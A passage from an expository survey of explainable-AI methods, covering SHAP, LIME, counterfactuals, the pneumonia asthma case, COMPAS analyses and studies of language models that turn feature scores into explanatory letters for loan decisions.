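Bilodeau and colleagues prove this in general. They consider a user who relies only on the scores to tell apart two behaviours near the applicant, such as risk that rises with debt and risk that falls. Any rule the user applies has one worst-case chance of being right when risk rises and another when it falls. For any complete and linear method, these two chances add up to at most one. Guessing achieves the same total, since tossing a coin gives one half for each and always answering "rises" gives one and zero.

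For any behaviour near the applicant and any score, the proof constructs a model that has both. As in the table, it does this by changing the model's outputs away from the applicant until the comparison group's average gives the chosen score. At least some of the comparison group must therefore lie outside the neighbourhood in question. The class of models must also be flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way further off, as neural networks of moderate size can.

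The theorem concerns the worst case, which may not occur in networks trained on real data. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, including one on credit approval. They tested whether feature scores could show if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all experiments. On tables of data, LIME and plain gradients (the model's slope at the applicant's own values) sometimes did much better, but not reliably. On images, every method performed about as well as guessing.

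SHAP compares an applicant with a group, whereas the experiments tested what would happen if her own details changed slightly, so these results do not show that SHAP miscalculates. But she needs to know the effect of such changes if she plans to apply again, and a letter saying "your debt added 5 points" encourages her to read the SHAP score as a measure of that effect.

Plain gradients do answer her question for small enough changes, and all the methods succeed if the model is linear. Otherwise, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times. They estimate that when ten features are checked for sensitivity to a 5 per cent change, about 20,000 runs would catch more than 90 per cent of the cases where the output moves by over 1 per cent, with no false alarms. The estimate assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change. An applicant who asks about one specific change needs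 only one run.

### What an explanation rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) require even less of an explanation in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*. Suppose a reader knows what general kind of model the bank uses and what it estimated for one applicant. Many models of that kind would fit these facts, and their outputs for other applicants would differ in many ways. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if, for some samples of other applicants, it rules out at least one pattern of outputs that was possible before.

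SHAP fails this test for decision trees of unlimited depth. An applicant's SHAP scores depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for people, real or invented, who share at least one value with her, such as exactly the same income. A deep enough tree can put each of the other applicants in a tiny region containing nobody who shares a value with her, and then give those applicants any outputs without changing her scores. A tree with at most, say, five questions on any path can't do this, so the scores become informative if the reader knows the tree has such a limit.

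How much an applicant can learn from a counterfactual depends on what the search guarantees. An ordinary search doesn't rule out that someone more similar to her would also have succeeded. For a complex model, its result describes only one point. If she raises her income to exactly the suggested figure and nothing else changes, she will succeed, but if her debt also changes by a few pounds, acceptance is no longer guaranteed. A counterfactual that is provably the nearest gives her much more information, because it guarantees that everyone closer to her than that point would be refused, however complex the model is.

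The same is true of rules such as "the bank refuses everyone with an income below £20,000 and debts above £10,000". A rule without exceptions is informative about any model, but if the rule holds for only 95 per cent of the people it covers, a complex enough model could still treat any particular sample of them in any way. So a partial explanation is informative about any model only if it is guaranteed to hold over a whole region. Günther and colleagues note that practical counterfactual searches do not provide this guarantee.

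Günther and colleagues count an explanation as informative only if it rules something out with certainty. This requirement is strict, since a reader with good grounds for thinking that most trained models vary smoothly might learn something from a SHAP score anyway. Günther and colleagues leave that probabilistic case to future work and accept that uninformative explanations can still help with debugging and exploring data.

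### Explainers that disagree

People who use several of these methods often find that the results conflict. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of the data scientists they interviewed, 84 per cent had encountered it in their daily work. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods and found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that people widely treat as interchangeable. Han and colleagues note that practitioners often choose between conflicting results by personal preference.

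Some disagreement between explanation methods is harmless. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that two methods may be computing different quantities, in which case they shouldn't be expected to agree. A conflict is evidence of a fault only if both methods explain the same output, use the same comparison group and alter the inputs in the same way. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the primary model so that explanation methods agree about it more often. That would spare users some confusion, but two methods that agree can still both be wrong.

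The way data is recorded can also alter an explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) kept a classifier fixed and grouped one continuous input, age, into bands. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8 per cent of people. Depending on the set-up, 45 to 94 per cent of people kept the same predicted class but had a large change in their SHAP scores. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP across repeats of the same explanation. Variation between repeats is harder to excuse than disagreement between methods, because the question is the same each time.

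### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Explanations can also differ because the models do. Researchers call a group of models that predict about equally well a *Rashomon set*, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) concerns models that predict equally well from gene activity but point to different genes. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) compares two collections of accurate models for the same task. On a scale from 0 to 1, one input's importance was near 0 or near 1 in most models in one collection, but between 0.25 and 0.6 in many models in the other.

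Each explanation may be faithful to its own model, but it would be a mistake to read any one of them as a fact about disease or borrowers, because an equally good model would have supported a different conclusion.

A lender could also exploit the choice between models. If several are equally accurate and only some rely heavily on postcode, it can adopt one that does not and truthfully report that postcode hardly mattered. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) calls this risk "explanation hackability" and measures it by how much near-best models differ in which inputs are most important. If even the most widely shared important input is missing from many models' lists of top inputs, a developer has many explanations to choose from.

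The same problem affects surrogates, since several trees may match the primary model equally well while testing different conditions. But having many good models supports Rudin's case, because the more models predict equally well, the more likely it is that at least one is simple enough to read.

### Testing explainers against a known answer

Researchers usually cannot check whether an explanation of an opaque model is right, because nobody knows the true importance of each input. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, avoided this problem by running explainers on a model that people can read. They used an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each input and terms for some pairs of inputs, then sums them, so its importances are known exactly. They trained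 it on an American health survey of 442,067 people to identify those who had had a heart attack.

The researchers compared each explainer's ranking of the inputs with the true ranking using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Kernel SHAP scored 0.724 with 25 samples and 0.870 with 500. If there are no ties, it put about 86 per cent of pairs of inputs in the right order with 25 samples and 94 per cent with 500. LIME stayed near 0.63, or about 81 per cent of pairs, however many samples it had. LIME's ten most important inputs and the true ten had an overlap of 0.45 (the number of inputs on both lists divided by the number on at least one), which means they shared about six inputs.

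Kernel SHAP's ranking improved with more samples, so much of its error probably came from estimation. More samples did not help LIME, which suggests that it was measuring something other than the model's importances. The test suits SHAP unusually well. Exact SHAP scores recover each curve's contribution when a model only adds up separate curves, and this model differs only in having terms for pairs of features. Kernel SHAP might do worse on a model with more complicated interactions.

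Bin Tareaf and colleagues also ran a faster version of SHAP on a different model, a large collection of decision trees, and compared its ranking of the inputs with the readable model's. Agreement between the two rankings levelled off at 0.884, but some of the gap may reflect real differences between the models. All these scores measure importance across the whole survey, so an explainer could score well and still explain an individual's result badly.

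### Models built to be read

The same study compared the readable model's accuracy with that of nine other models. The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random person who has had a heart attack than to a random person who has not. After they removed two inputs that largely recorded a diagnosis already made, the readable model scored 0.8430 and the best of the other nine scored 0.8440. The readable model took 0.1 seconds to score about 88,000 people, while the most accurate one took over 19 minutes.

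Because the researchers could read the model, they could also better understand why it missed a larger share of heart attacks in women. At the chosen threshold, it detected 75.4 per cent of women's heart attacks and 89.0 per cent of men's. Deleting every term that involved sex reduced the gap but did not close it, because other inputs carried much of the same information. Also adjusting the model's baseline for each sex cut the gap to about one percentage point. Standard corrections that also work on opaque models did equally well, so the advantage of the readable model was that the researchers could see what the correction changed.

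Rudin expects such results whenever the data are a table of meaningful features. For example, a model with three rules, using only age and number of past crimes, predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of those entries, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain an error. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, she found that algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. Her team gained much more by reading the models, noticing problems in the data and correcting them. Peng had complained that people learn nothing about the data from opaque models, and in this project such models could have left those problems unnoticed. Rudin thinks a major obstacle to using simple models is commercial, since a company can hardly charge for each prediction from three rules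 that anyone can copy.

Language models are a harder case. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, answers Rudin that "one cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree", and proposes using the language model for only part of the work. In a decision about welfare benefits, the language model would read the claimant's documents and extract facts such as income and residency. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities connecting them, would then do the reasoning. Experts would specify the network in advance, and a claimant could challenge any link in it. Leonelli reports no tests of this design and acknowledges that translating ordinary language into the network's variables remains unsolved. The language model's step would still be opaque, but a claimant could check the extracted facts against her own documents.

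Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, instead build readable parts into the language model. Their company, Guide Labs, trained Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters. Just before the model chooses its words, its internal numbers pass through a layer that represents more than 33,000 labelled concepts and has a part for information that no label covers. The layer adds up the contributions, so the developers can calculate exactly how much each concept raised or lowered the score of a possible word. They can also strengthen or suppress a concept to change what the model writes.

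Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the concept layer from the effect of less training. Madsen and colleagues measured the layer's effect more directly by training models of various sizes with and without it. They found a small loss in performance that did not grow with model size, and the larger models relied more on the labelled concepts. However, the exact accounting covers only the final step from concepts to words. An ordinary neural network still determines which concepts become active, and no comparable sum explains how.

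## What cannot be explained when the model lacked the context

Even a model that people can read in full may have learned from records that leave out something important. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a well-known case from the mid-1990s. A large American project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients.

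### The asthma rule

Neural networks were the most accurate of these models. On one data set, a network had an 86 per cent chance of giving a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, compared with 77 per cent for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted inputs. Another system was less accurate but learned rules that people could read, including one that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

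Doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor, so the rule looked wrong. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that when the team asked the project's doctors about it, they thought it was probably a true pattern, because people with asthma notice breathing trouble early and get to hospital sooner, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. As a result, they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The models' inputs included asthma but not the care that followed. The doctors' account is convincing, although neither paper gives figures comparing the two groups' treatment.

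The rule is dangerous, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 5 per cent of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20 per cent die without it, while 11 per cent of patients without asthma die. If the hospital has always sent its asthma patients to intensive care, a model trained on its records will estimate a risk of 5 per cent for a patient with asthma and 11 per cent for one without.

An explainer that queries this model will faithfully report that asthma lowers the estimate by 6 percentage points. If the hospital then starts sending home everyone with an estimate below 8 per cent, 200 of every 1,000 asthma patients will die instead of 50, and the explanation will have given the doctors a reason to send them home. The estimate of 5 per cent is accurate only if asthma patients continue to receive intensive care. Testing the model on other patients from the same hospital would not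 have revealed the problem, because those with asthma had received intensive care too.

Even the direction of the pattern depends on the hospital's habits. If a share $q$ of asthma patients receive intensive care, their recorded death rate, as a percentage, is:

$$5q+20(1-q)=20-15q$$

This is below 11 only if $q$ is more than 0.6. A hospital where asthma is equally dangerous, but where only half the asthma patients get intensive care, would record a death rate of 12.5 per cent among them, and a model trained there would learn that asthma raises the risk.

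The project's researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They knew how to correct the asthma pattern, but worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women might also have received more aggressive treatment, and the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on 14,199 patients from the project, of whom 10.86 per cent had died. It learned the asthma pattern again. It also learned that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier or more aggressive care accounts for both.

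Because this model is a sum of separate terms, an expert can delete the asthma term or change it so that asthma raises the risk. Caruana warns that removing asthma from the data before training would not solve the problem, presumably because related inputs such as wheezing could carry the same pattern. If the hospital never left an asthma patient untreated, the expert cannot calculate the 20 per cent from its records and has to set the term's new value by medical judgement.

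### Why context drops out of the explanation

Let $f$ be the finished model, $X$ a patient's inputs and $C$ the context, in this case whether she received intensive care. The same inputs always give the same output, so:

$$I(C;f(X)\mid X)=H(f(X)\mid X)-H(f(X)\mid X,C)=0-0=0$$

$H$ measures uncertainty. The quantity on the left, called conditional mutual information, is how much someone who already knows $X$ can learn about the output from $C$. Since $X$ determines the output, there is no uncertainty left for $C$ to reduce. If two patients have identical inputs and only one received intensive care, the model gives them the same estimate, and the difference in their care cannot explain it.

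The equation applies only to somebody who knows $X$. Somebody who doesn't know $X$ but hears that a patient went straight to intensive care can infer that she is more likely to have asthma, and therefore that the model's estimate is more likely to have been low. Context can also explain the inputs themselves, as the loan applicant's stay in hospital explains her two missed payments.

Context can explain why the model learned a pattern. Applying a training procedure $A$ to a set of records $D$ produces the model, so $f=A(D)$, and the hospital's treatment of its patients helped to produce $D$. Different treatment would have led to different records and therefore a different model. Intensive care therefore helps to explain why the model associates asthma with low risk, even though the finished model does not use it to calculate 5 per cent from a patient's inputs.

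The missing context $C$ also matters for deciding what to do. Let $Y$ be whether the patient dies. In a hospital that gives only some asthma patients intensive care, knowing who received it improves predictions of who will survive, so $I(C;Y\mid X)$ is greater than zero. This information can therefore be vital for the patient even when it doesn't help explain the model's output. An explainer that lists intensive care among the reasons for that output is wrong about the model, even if its medical claim is correct. This error is more likely when the explainer is a language model with medical knowledge.

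### What an explainer would need to know

An explainer that can only query the model can answer just one of these questions about a patient with asthma:

| Question | What could answer it |
|---|---|
| How would her estimate change if she didn't have asthma? | Queries to the model |
| Did asthma patients in the records die less often? | The training data |
| Did they receive different care? | Hospital documents, or doctors who worked there |
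| What would happen if she went home? | Medical knowledge, a trial, or records of similar patients who went home |

The training data can also show where a model lacks evidence for its estimates. In Caruana and colleagues' readable model, the estimate hardly changed for heart rates between 40 and 120 beats a minute. An explainer with only query access would report that heart rate makes little difference in that range. The researchers checked the data and found no patient with a recorded rate in that range. Ninety-one per cent of patients had a recorded rate of zero, apparently because staff entered zero when a patient's rate was normal or not measured. A doctor who entered a real heart rate of 80 would get an estimate that no patient's record supported.

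The gap was visible in the data, but guessing the reason required knowing what a normal heart rate is. Experts' guesses can also be wrong. The same model's estimates jump slightly at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement around 65 may have changed people's insurance and activity, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently. They add that the second jump may be an artefact of the model. Experts can often find a reasonable explanation for a pattern that isn't real, so their explanations need checking too.

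### Explaining a score and interpreting it

*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), written for the American standards agency NIST, distinguishes explanation from interpretation, which people often confuse. An explanation describes the mechanism that produced an output. An interpretation tells users what the output means for them, given the system's purpose and their own goals. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

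Broniatowski gives the example of a model that estimates a 5 to 10 per cent chance that a patient's respiratory infection is bacterial. An explanation would list her symptoms and the weight the model gives to each, and show how they add up to that figure. An interpretation would be that antibiotics are very unlikely to help, that they could cause side effects, and that unnecessary prescriptions harm other people by encouraging resistance. The model's inputs don't include the facts about side effects and resistance. A doctor might still prescribe antibiotics if she knows that this patient is unusually prone to bacterial infections.

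Context belongs in interpretation, but knowing a system's purpose isn't enough to interpret its output. The pneumonia models were meant to find patients who did not need to be in hospital. A doctor who knew only that would take an estimate of 5 per cent as a reason to send the patient home. She also needs to know that the figure describes people who received intensive care. Later experiments test how well people use such knowledge when a model lacks it.

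Caruana points out that the same model could suit an insurance company, which needs to predict how many patients will survive to set prices and put aside money for their care. As long as hospitals keep treating asthma patients aggressively, the low estimate is the right one for the insurer.

### Advice that changes the score

People naturally read a counterfactual explanation as advice about what to do. The pneumonia model gave patients a lower estimated risk if nobody had measured their blood urea nitrogen, which can indicate kidney damage. Caruana and colleagues think doctors tended not to order the test for patients who looked healthy. The counterfactual "Your estimate would have been lower without the blood test" could be true, but skipping the test would not make the patient healthier.

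A loan applicant has more reason to care about the score itself, because the bank uses it to decide. Even so, a counterfactual can mislead her if changing one input would change another. Suppose a bank's model uses only income and debt, both in thousands of pounds:

$$\text{estimated risk (\%)}=20-0.2\times\text{income}+0.5\times\text{debt}$$

An applicant who earns £50,000 and owes £8,000 gets an estimate of 14 per cent, above the bank's limit of 10 per cent. A counterfactual that changes only her income will show that she needed to earn £70,000.

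Suppose she would use £300 of every extra £1,000 she earned to pay off her debt. Each extra £1,000 would cut her estimate by 0.2 points directly and by another 0.15 through the lower debt, so she would need to earn only about £11,500 more instead of £20,000. Or suppose the only way to get a £70,000 job is to borrow £6,000 for training. Her estimate would then be 13 per cent, and the bank would refuse her again.

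Querying the model cannot reveal which of these situations she is in, because its formula is the same in both. The answer depends on how a change in her income would affect her debt, which is a causal question. The bank's old records are not enough to answer it either. If high earners in the records owe less, they may have used their income to pay off debts, or people with few debts may have found it easier to train for better jobs.

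The bank could avoid the problem by saying only that it will approve her if her file shows an income of £70,000 and a debt of £8,000 when she next applies. This makes no claim about how she could reach those figures, but it does require the bank to keep the same model and limit until she applies again.

### When the explainer knows less than the model

Explainers can also lack information that the model had. In the dispute over the COMPAS risk score, for example, Northpointe, the company that owns COMPAS, kept the formula secret, so outsiders could not even run queries. They had only the scores that real defendants had received.

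ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida. ProPublica fitted a regression to 6,172 defendants to predict who would score above "low" from their race, sex, age band, number of earlier offences, the seriousness of the charge, and whether they reoffended within two years. With the other factors held constant, black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. On a separate score for violent crime, they were 77 per cent more likely to do so. In its news story, ProPublica wrote that the test had "isolated the effect of race".

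Many of COMPAS's inputs were missing from the regression. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) lists the inputs outsiders could obtain, which included none of the 12 items about work and education and none of the 10 about substance abuse. A regression attributes the effect of a missing input to the included variables that are correlated with it. Suppose a risk score adds 2 points for unemployment and ignores race, and that 30 per cent of one racial group and 10 per cent of another are unemployed. The first group will score 0.4 points higher on average, and a regression that includes race but not employment will attribute those 0.4 points to race.

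Rudin and colleagues also object to ProPublica's three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45 and over 45). Younger defendants get higher scores, and the difference in scores between an 18-year-old and a 24-year-old can be large. If the black defendants in a band are younger on average than the white defendants, some of the effect of age will look like an effect of race.

To work out how COMPAS uses age, Rudin and colleagues plotted defendants' raw scores against their ages and traced the lower edge of the points. They assumed people on this edge had the lowest possible risk on everything else, so the edge would show the contribution of age alone. Northpointe's guide gave a formula in which each year of age lowers the score by a fixed amount, which would make the edge a straight line. Instead, the edge for the general score fell by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.033 a year until about 50, and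 by 0.021 a year after that.

They then subtracted this age effect and tried to predict the rest of each score from criminal history, with and without race. Adding race reduced the prediction error by only about 2 to 3 per cent, so they concluded that any remaining dependence on race is weak at most. But they lacked the same inputs that ProPublica lacked, and they acknowledge that they cannot verify their reconstruction.

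Northpointe's reply exposed another problem with analyzing COMPAS from outside. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) report that, according to the company, COMPAS counts arrests, whereas they had counted charges. They had found little sign that the general score depended on criminal history, but the relationship was somewhat clearer when they repeated the analysis with arrests. Northpointe also described the formula in its guide as informal, which makes documentation less reliable than it might seem.

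Even the number of inputs is in dispute. Critics often give 137, the number of items COMPAS collects. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violence score uses at most 26 of them. *Official Response to Science Advances*, from equivant (Northpointe's newer trading name), gives "six inputs only". The company may be counting combined scales instead of individual questions, but outsiders cannot check this.

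ProPublica had already defended its regression in 2016, before Rudin and colleagues published their criticism. It told Northpointe that it was looking for a relationship between race and high scores after allowing for other factors. That is a reasonable question about who gets high scores, and answering it doesn't require a copy of the formula. This aim also explains why the regression included whether people later reoffended, which COMPAS could not have known. However, the crude age bands are a problem for this purpose too, and the phrase "isolated the effect of race" suggests a stronger conclusion than the regression could support.

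ProPublica's other main finding does not depend on the missing inputs, because anyone can calculate it from the scores and later criminal records. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of the black defendants and 23 per cent of the white defendants as higher risk. Rudin and colleagues respond that a model using only age would be just as unfair by this measure, which challenges the interpretation of the gap but not its size. They also credit ProPublica with publishing its data and code, without which they could not have found the flaws in its analysis.

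### From the model to the world

Scientists often use post-hoc explanations to learn about the thing a model predicts, such as a disease. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that even a perfectly reliable model and a perfectly faithful explanation are not enough to justify a claim about how that thing works. Researchers test reliability by comparing predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model, so neither test examines what causes the outcomes.

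Oh and Jin discuss three cases, each harder to detect than the one before. In the first, networks learned to identify COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Explanations showed that the networks relied partly on the letters that mark the left or right side of an image. These markers helped to tell infected and uninfected people apart because the two groups' X-rays had come from different sources. The explanations were faithful, but they did not distinguish a marker from a genuine sign of disease. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

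In the second case, the misleading feature predicts correctly in every setting researchers can test. Suppose sick patients always lie differently for their X-rays. One model recognises the disease and another recognises the position, and both make the same predictions. Data from more hospitals will not distinguish the models unless the pattern breaks somewhere. Researchers need an X-ray of a sick patient lying as healthy patients do. They could create one by editing an image, or look for a ward that X-rays every patient in the same position. To do either, they must already know something about the disease or about how hospitals take X-rays.

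The third case is a model that predicts correctly for every possible input. Another model could give the same answers through a different mechanism, so faithful explanations of the two would differ. A scientist who happened to have the model that works as nature does would believe something true, but only by luck, because the other model would have given her equally good evidence.

The pneumonia example supports their conclusion more simply. A model that perfectly predicted deaths in the hospital as it was then run would still give asthma patients a low risk, and a perfect explanation of the model would still show that asthma lowers the predicted risk. Neither would show what happens when the hospital changes its treatment.

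Oh and Jin accept that if researchers build causal knowledge into a model, a faithful explanation of the model can describe the world, but they point out that the causal knowledge then came from the researchers. Their claim concerns only what a model and its explanation can establish on their own. They think that careful scientists already look for other evidence before publishing.

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME, and found that 42 per cent drew conclusions about the data itself from the explanations. One claimed to show what makes hotel guests satisfied. Ragodos and colleagues then tested both methods on simulated data in which each input had a known, constant effect on the outcome. The explanations often got even the direction of an effect wrong, and did worse as the number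 of inputs grew.

With SHAP, this can happen even if the model is perfect and the score is correct. Suppose risk rises by one point for every £1,000 of debt, and the average debt is £10,000. A borrower who owes £6,000 gets a SHAP score of −4 for debt because she owes less than average. A researcher could misread the minus sign as meaning that debt lowers risk. Ragodos and colleagues suggest dividing each score by the borrower's difference from the average. Here the difference is −£4,000, so the result is −4 ÷ −4 = 1 point per £1,000, which is the correct effect. They found that such corrections reduce the problem but don't remove it. They would accept using these explanations to propose hypotheses about data, but not to confirm them.

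*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that this is a worthwhile scientific role. Oh draws on the philosopher Emily Sullivan, who holds that people can learn about the world from a model whose workings they don't understand. Sullivan argues that "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it represents, limits what they can learn. A model alone can suggest how something might work, but scientists need evidence from outside the model to show that it does work that way.

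Oh's main example is a study of pancreatic tissue from people with type 2 diabetes. Researchers trained networks to recognise diseased tissue and used several explanation methods to see which parts of the images mattered. From the results, they noticed fat cells near the islets, the clusters of cells that produce insulin and other hormones. They then measured the distances directly and found that, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass, islets were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes. That measurement is better evidence than the explanation that prompted it, although it doesn't show whether the fat cells contribute to the disease. Oh acknowledges that the argument rests mainly on this one study.

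The asthma rule could have been useful in the same way. The doctors who saw it suggested that fast, intensive treatment was saving asthma patients, so other pneumonia patients might benefit from it too. Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to vary patients' care at random just to collect better data. Researchers could instead compare similar patients at hospitals with different admission policies, if the hospitals had recorded each patient's care.

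## Language models that turn feature scores into prose

Unlike SHAP and LIME, which attach no meaning to the names of a model's inputs, a language model has learned from ordinary text what collateral is and why lenders ask for it. It can therefore turn a table of feature scores into a letter that a loan applicant can read. But what it has learned about borrowers in general can also lead it to write an explanation that contradicts the table.

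### From a score table to a letter

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, describe the usual way to produce an *explanatory narrative*, a short text that presents feature scores as a connected account of one decision. The primary model makes its prediction, SHAP scores the inputs, and a program assembles a prompt for a language model. Their prompt contains:

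1. background on the data and on what the primary model predicts
2. a description of what SHAP scores mean
3. the person's details, with averages or distributions for accepted people, the model's estimate and the cut-off
4. the three inputs with the largest SHAP scores
5. instructions to explain the decision in at most 250 words, without quoting the scores, and to say what the person should do next

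One example comes from German Credit, a collection of 1,000 loan applications from 1970s Germany. The primary model estimated the applicant's risk at 70 per cent, and the cut-off for refusal was 25 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, wrote that the length of the loan had counted most against the applicant, at 48 months compared with an average of about 18 among approved applicants. It ranked a low checking account balance second and wrote that the applicant's credit history had helped slightly. All of this matched the SHAP table.

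### How readers respond

Readers tend to like these narratives. In a survey reported in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023), about 92 per cent of respondents who were not data scientists agreed that narratives based on SHAP scores were easy to interpret. For *LLMs for XAI*, Zytek and colleagues (2024) asked 20 people to compare narratives with bar charts. Twelve preferred the narratives overall and four preferred the charts, while eleven found the narratives easier to understand and five the charts. They tested only their best-rated narratives, so typical ones might do less well.

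There is also some evidence that narratives improve understanding. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) report in *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions* that the narratives Martens and colleagues tested helped people summarise a model's decisions more accurately than raw SHAP output did.

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) found that well-written narratives did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks about forecasts of a household's electricity use. When the task was to judge how large a forecast's error was, accuracy was 41.7 per cent with the SHAP scores and the model's overall error figures, and 39.2 per cent when a narrative was added. In another task, narratives made it harder to spot unreliable forecasts. Two language models did the tasks in place of non-expert readers, so people might respond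 differently.

### What a narrative adds to the scores

Claude's letter also contained claims that the SHAP table could not support. Claude wrote that a low balance "signals limited financial cushion", which raised concerns about repayment. The primary model was a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that sort applicants by details such as their account category. It had no input for a financial cushion and no information about why people repay. Claude added this explanation, which may well be true of borrowers, using context that the primary model did not have.

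The letter also recommended a smaller loan with a term closer to 18 months. The prompt did not include the SHAP score for the loan amount, because the amount was outside the top three inputs, and the procedure did not include running the primary model with a shorter loan. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that SHAP scores are a poor guide to what happens when an input changes. The bank could check each suggestion by running its model once more.

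Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, developed automatic checks for the parts of a narrative that do have a right answer. For each input, they check the value (was the loan really for 48 months?), the sign (did it count for or against the applicant?) and the rank (was it really the most important?). A second language model lists the narrative's claims, and the list can then be compared with the SHAP table. Van den Bulck and colleagues score each kind of claim as:

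$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{\text{claims that match the table}}{\text{claims found in the narrative}}$$

If a letter discusses three inputs, gives figures for two and gets one right, its value accuracy is 1/2. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) counts a missing figure as correct, which would raise the result to 2/3 and so favours vague letters.

These researchers call a narrative faithful if it matches the SHAP table. That is a weaker requirement than faithfulness to the primary model, because a letter can copy the table perfectly and still have all of SHAP's problems.

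The reasons in a narrative are harder to check. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried scoring them by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model rates a text, but He and Martens found this uninformative and dropped it. At best, perplexity would have shown that a reason sounded normal. Claude's letter scored 100 per cent for values, signs and ranks, but those scores didn't cover the financial cushion or the advice.

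### Four hundred adverse decisions

Van den Bulck and colleagues applied the checks to 100 adverse decisions from each of four data sets. Besides German Credit, they used data on employees in Saudi Arabia, Portuguese secondary-school students and American law students. The decisions in these three were hypothetical: denying promotion to employees a model predicted would leave, assigning remedial classes to students it predicted would fail, and rejecting law school applicants it predicted would fail the bar exam.

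Five language models wrote letters to these people from three versions of the prompt. One version disclosed protected attributes such as sex, age or race, and another withheld them. The third swapped one attribute, for example by describing a woman as a man, and kept all other details the same. The primary models had not used these attributes, and every prompt included that fact.

With the attributes disclosed, the percentages of correct claims were:

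| Language model | Values | Signs | Ranks | Signs, German Credit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 | 98.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 | 92.7 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 | 60.5 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 | 67.8 |

GPT-4o mini did little better than chance on German Credit, where guessing would get about half the signs right. In 86 per cent of all sign errors, the letter gave something that had helped the person as a reason for the adverse decision. The two small models, GPT-4o mini and Ministral 14B, did this with more than half of the helpful inputs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 3 per cent. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements "plausible falsehoods" because they sound reasonable but contradict the SHAP table.

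Sign accuracy was lowest on German Credit, mainly because three details that sounded bad had lowered the estimated risk: no checking account, no savings or an unknown amount, and a "critical" credit history. These details accounted for 43 per cent of the sign errors in that data set. GPT-4o mini never described them correctly, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so 80 to 94 per cent of the time.

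GPT-4o mini's error matters because most people would probably have made the same guess. SHAP scores do not explain why a critical credit history lowered the estimate. Perhaps loan officers had approved such people only when the rest of their application was strong, much as hospitals gave asthma patients extra care. A faithful letter would have sounded odd, which might have prompted someone at the bank to investigate. Doctors caught the asthma rule because it looked wrong, but they might have missed it if a language model's explanation had stated that asthma raised the estimate.

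GPT-4o mini made a similar mistake with the Saudi employees. Having one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour, but the model reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment".

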